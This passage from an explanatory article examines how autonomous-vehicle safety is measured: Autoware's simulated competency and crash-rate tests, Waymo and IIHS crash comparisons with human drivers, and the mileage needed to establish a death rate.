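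Even a crash rate per mile can mislead if the units don't match. According to Waymo, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company that counts its own crashed vehicles should compare itself with the second figure, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would seem nearly twice as dangerous when compared with the first.

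The location matters too. On freeways, Scanlon and colleagues found 2.4 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix.

### Grading caution as well as crashes

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose two tests that an independent body could give any automated vehicle. One consists of staged encounters, much like a human driving test. The other estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. Nearly all the results they report in *Part II* (2026) come from simulations of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. In these simulations, the program received the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images.

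The staged test covers 14 competencies, such as responding to a cut-in, in 783 cases. The researchers ran each case three times. They set the difficulty by comparing the braking each case requires with how hard human drivers brake in recorded traffic. For example, a cut-in that requires between 1.96 and 4.41 m/s² is a medium risk, because only 1 to 10 per cent of human drivers brake harder than that when another vehicle cuts in. The test leaves out trivial and impossible cases. A vehicle fails a competency if it collides even once in any run.

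When there is no collision, the test grades the vehicle's caution on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. One of the measures compares its lowest TTC in the encounter with those of two reference drivers, one who brakes immediately and one who takes 1.5 seconds to react:

$$G=\frac{\ln\left(T_{0}/T_{min}\right)}{\ln\left(T_{0}/T_{1.5}\right)}$$

*T*₀ and *T*₁.₅ are the lowest TTCs of the two reference drivers, and *T*ₘᵢₙ is the vehicle's own. A vehicle is ultra-conservative if it scores below −0.5, conservative between −0.5 and 0, normal between 0 and 1, assertive between 1 and 1.5, and aggressive at 1.5 or more. If the reference TTCs are 4 and 2 seconds, a vehicle with a lowest TTC of 3 seconds scores 0.42 and is normal. A vehicle with a lowest TTC of 1.2 seconds is aggressive, and one with a lowest TTC of 6 seconds is ultra-conservative.

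Other measures, such as PET and clearance, have similar scales, and the most aggressive result determines the grade. Some of the boundaries come from studies of human drivers, but others are the researchers' engineering choices, so the grades are only partly a comparison with human behaviour.

Autoware passed six of the 14 competencies. The table shows seven of them.

| Competency | Cases | Runs with a collision (%) | Result |
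|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to a cut-in | 36 | 0 | Pass |
| Following another vehicle | 40 | 0 | Pass |
| Responding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 | Pass |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6 | Fail |
| Responding to a vehicle merging into a roundabout | 74 | 45.9 | Fail |
| Responding to an oncoming vehicle in its lane | 51 | 71.2 | Fail |
| Responding to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8 | Fail |

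The strict pass rule is harder to meet in competencies with more cases. Autoware failed the left turn because of seven collisions in 273 runs and passed the cut-in with none in 108. If those 108 runs were a random sample, the true collision rate in the cut-in could still be almost 3 per cent, so the two collision rates may not differ much.

Autoware was often too cautious in the competencies it passed. It overreacted to the other vehicle in 81 per cent of cut-in runs. Liu, Wang and colleagues count excess caution as a fault because it slows traffic, and because a vehicle that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect may be hit from behind. However, excess caution doesn't affect whether the vehicle passes. The cases also seem to involve only the tested vehicle and one other road user, with nobody behind it. The test would need traffic behind the vehicle to show whether a slow policy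 like iPLAN's endangers others.

The crash-rate test takes place in a simulated town where human drivers make mistakes. Unlike an IDM driver, each simulated human may overlook one of its six nearest neighbours for a while. Liu, Wang and colleagues adjusted these errors to match crash records from Michigan. The simulated humans have 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records.

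At that rate, a test would take far too long, so the researchers make dangerous manoeuvres more frequent and correct for it afterwards. Each simulated drive *x* gets the weight

$$W(x)=\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

where *P* is its probability in normal traffic and *q* its probability in the test. Suppose a dangerous cut-in normally occurs in one encounter out of 10,000, and the test raises this to one in ten. Each resulting crash then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If half of these cut-ins end in a crash, 100 test encounters produce five crashes, and the estimated rate is 5 × 0.001 / 100, or one crash in 20,000 normal encounters.

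Over about 3,500 laps of the town, Autoware crashed an estimated 3.01 times per thousand miles (once every 530 kilometres), about 1,000 times the human rate.

Some of these crashes happened when Autoware had the right of way. In a roundabout, it responded to aggressive drivers only after they had pulled into its path. The other drivers were at fault, but Autoware could have prevented the crashes by slowing down earlier. Under a measure based on avoidable risk, like CARGO's, Autoware could still be partly responsible.

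The tests of real vehicles were only demonstrations. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases that the researchers staged on a test track with a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. Ten cases are far too few to establish a low failure rate. A Lincoln running Autoware drove on the same track among virtual vehicles and crashed in several ways, as it had in simulation.

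### What driverless fleets show

Driverless taxis provide crash data from real roads. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, is by Waymo's own researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and 11 types of crash. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the vehicles were in 79 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85 per cent reduction in suspected serious injuries.

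Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 |

An independent study supports the direction of these results. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Waymo has to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the description of each incident and kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

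The size of the advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. The human rate of injury crashes is 1.49 per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' study and 3.77 on Waymo's page. Waymo's benchmark includes an estimate of unreported injury crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its vehicles drive most. The periods and cities also differ. But Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 55 per cent below the lower benchmark.

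One criticism is that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Applying that ratio to the IIHS figures lowers the human rate to 2.7 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about half that.

Newer cars don't explain the difference either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with drivers of latest-generation cars, Waymo had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent fewer for injuries.

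Empty vehicles are a more serious problem for the injury figures because there are fewer people to injure. Nobody was on board in 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted. Among crashes above a certain severity, Jang found that someone was injured in 28 per cent of those with a driverless vehicle, but in 44 per cent when the driverless vehicle had passengers. The figure for human-driven vehicles was 66 per cent. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42 per cent of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles.

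Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that being safer than human drivers isn't good enough, and that crash counts omit other harms, such as blocking bike lanes and emergency vehicles. It also cites a report that Waymo's vehicles spend nearly 15 per cent more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars do. A rate per mile doesn't reflect the added risk from extra miles. If a driverless taxi had to drive 15 per cent farther for each trip, a 68 per cent reduction per mile would become a 63 per cent reduction per trip.

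These results provide little evidence about highways, since Waymo's comparison and the IIHS study both exclude freeways. Waymo's advantage is also much smaller in front-to-rear collisions, the kind of crash that matters most when vehicles follow one another. Its vehicles were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes when human drivers would have been in 169, compared with 15 and 404 at intersections.

We can't assume that other companies' driverless vehicles are as safe as Waymo's. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), those companies don't publish the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

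### Why deaths take hundreds of millions of miles

About 39,000 people died on US roads in 2024, according to an early estimate that Scanlon and colleagues cite. At roughly 3.2 trillion miles per year, that is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet needs to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides three by the death rate. If there is one death, the fleet needs about 390 million miles. To show that its rate is at most half the human rate, it needs about 490 million miles without a death.

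The unit matters here too, because a fatal crash often involves more than one vehicle. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. By this measure, about 140 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but human drivers would average only 1.1 over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

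Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed both the 140 million and 240 million figures, but those two figures apply only to a fleet with no deaths. Waymo's published categories combine deaths with serious injuries, so its page doesn't show whether its fleet had any deaths.

### iPLAN's crash rate and the human one

In chaotic traffic, iPLAN's vehicles crash about once every 5.1 kilometres, assuming one decision per second. American drivers are in a police-reported crash about once every 490,000 kilometres (3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles), so iPLAN's vehicles crash roughly 95,000 times as often. If police hear of only about half of all crashes, the ratio is still close to 50,000.

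This gap is far too large to come from differences in reporting or step length, so iPLAN's results provide no evidence that its policy is ready for a real road. But they can't be used to predict how often it would crash on one, because the simulated highway may be much more dangerous. Vehicles start in random positions and 30 per cent of the background drivers are aggressive, so a careful human driver might crash often there too.

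The Michigan test deals with this problem by adjusting the simulated human drivers until they crash about as often as real ones. Its thousandfold difference is therefore more likely to come from the vehicle than from the traffic. A simpler check in Wu and colleagues' simulator would be to fill the highway with background vehicles alone and measure how far they drive per crash. If they crashed once every 50 kilometres, for example, iPLAN's vehicles would be crashing about ten times as often as the background vehicles, and the remaining factor of nearly 10,000 would come from the simulated traffic.
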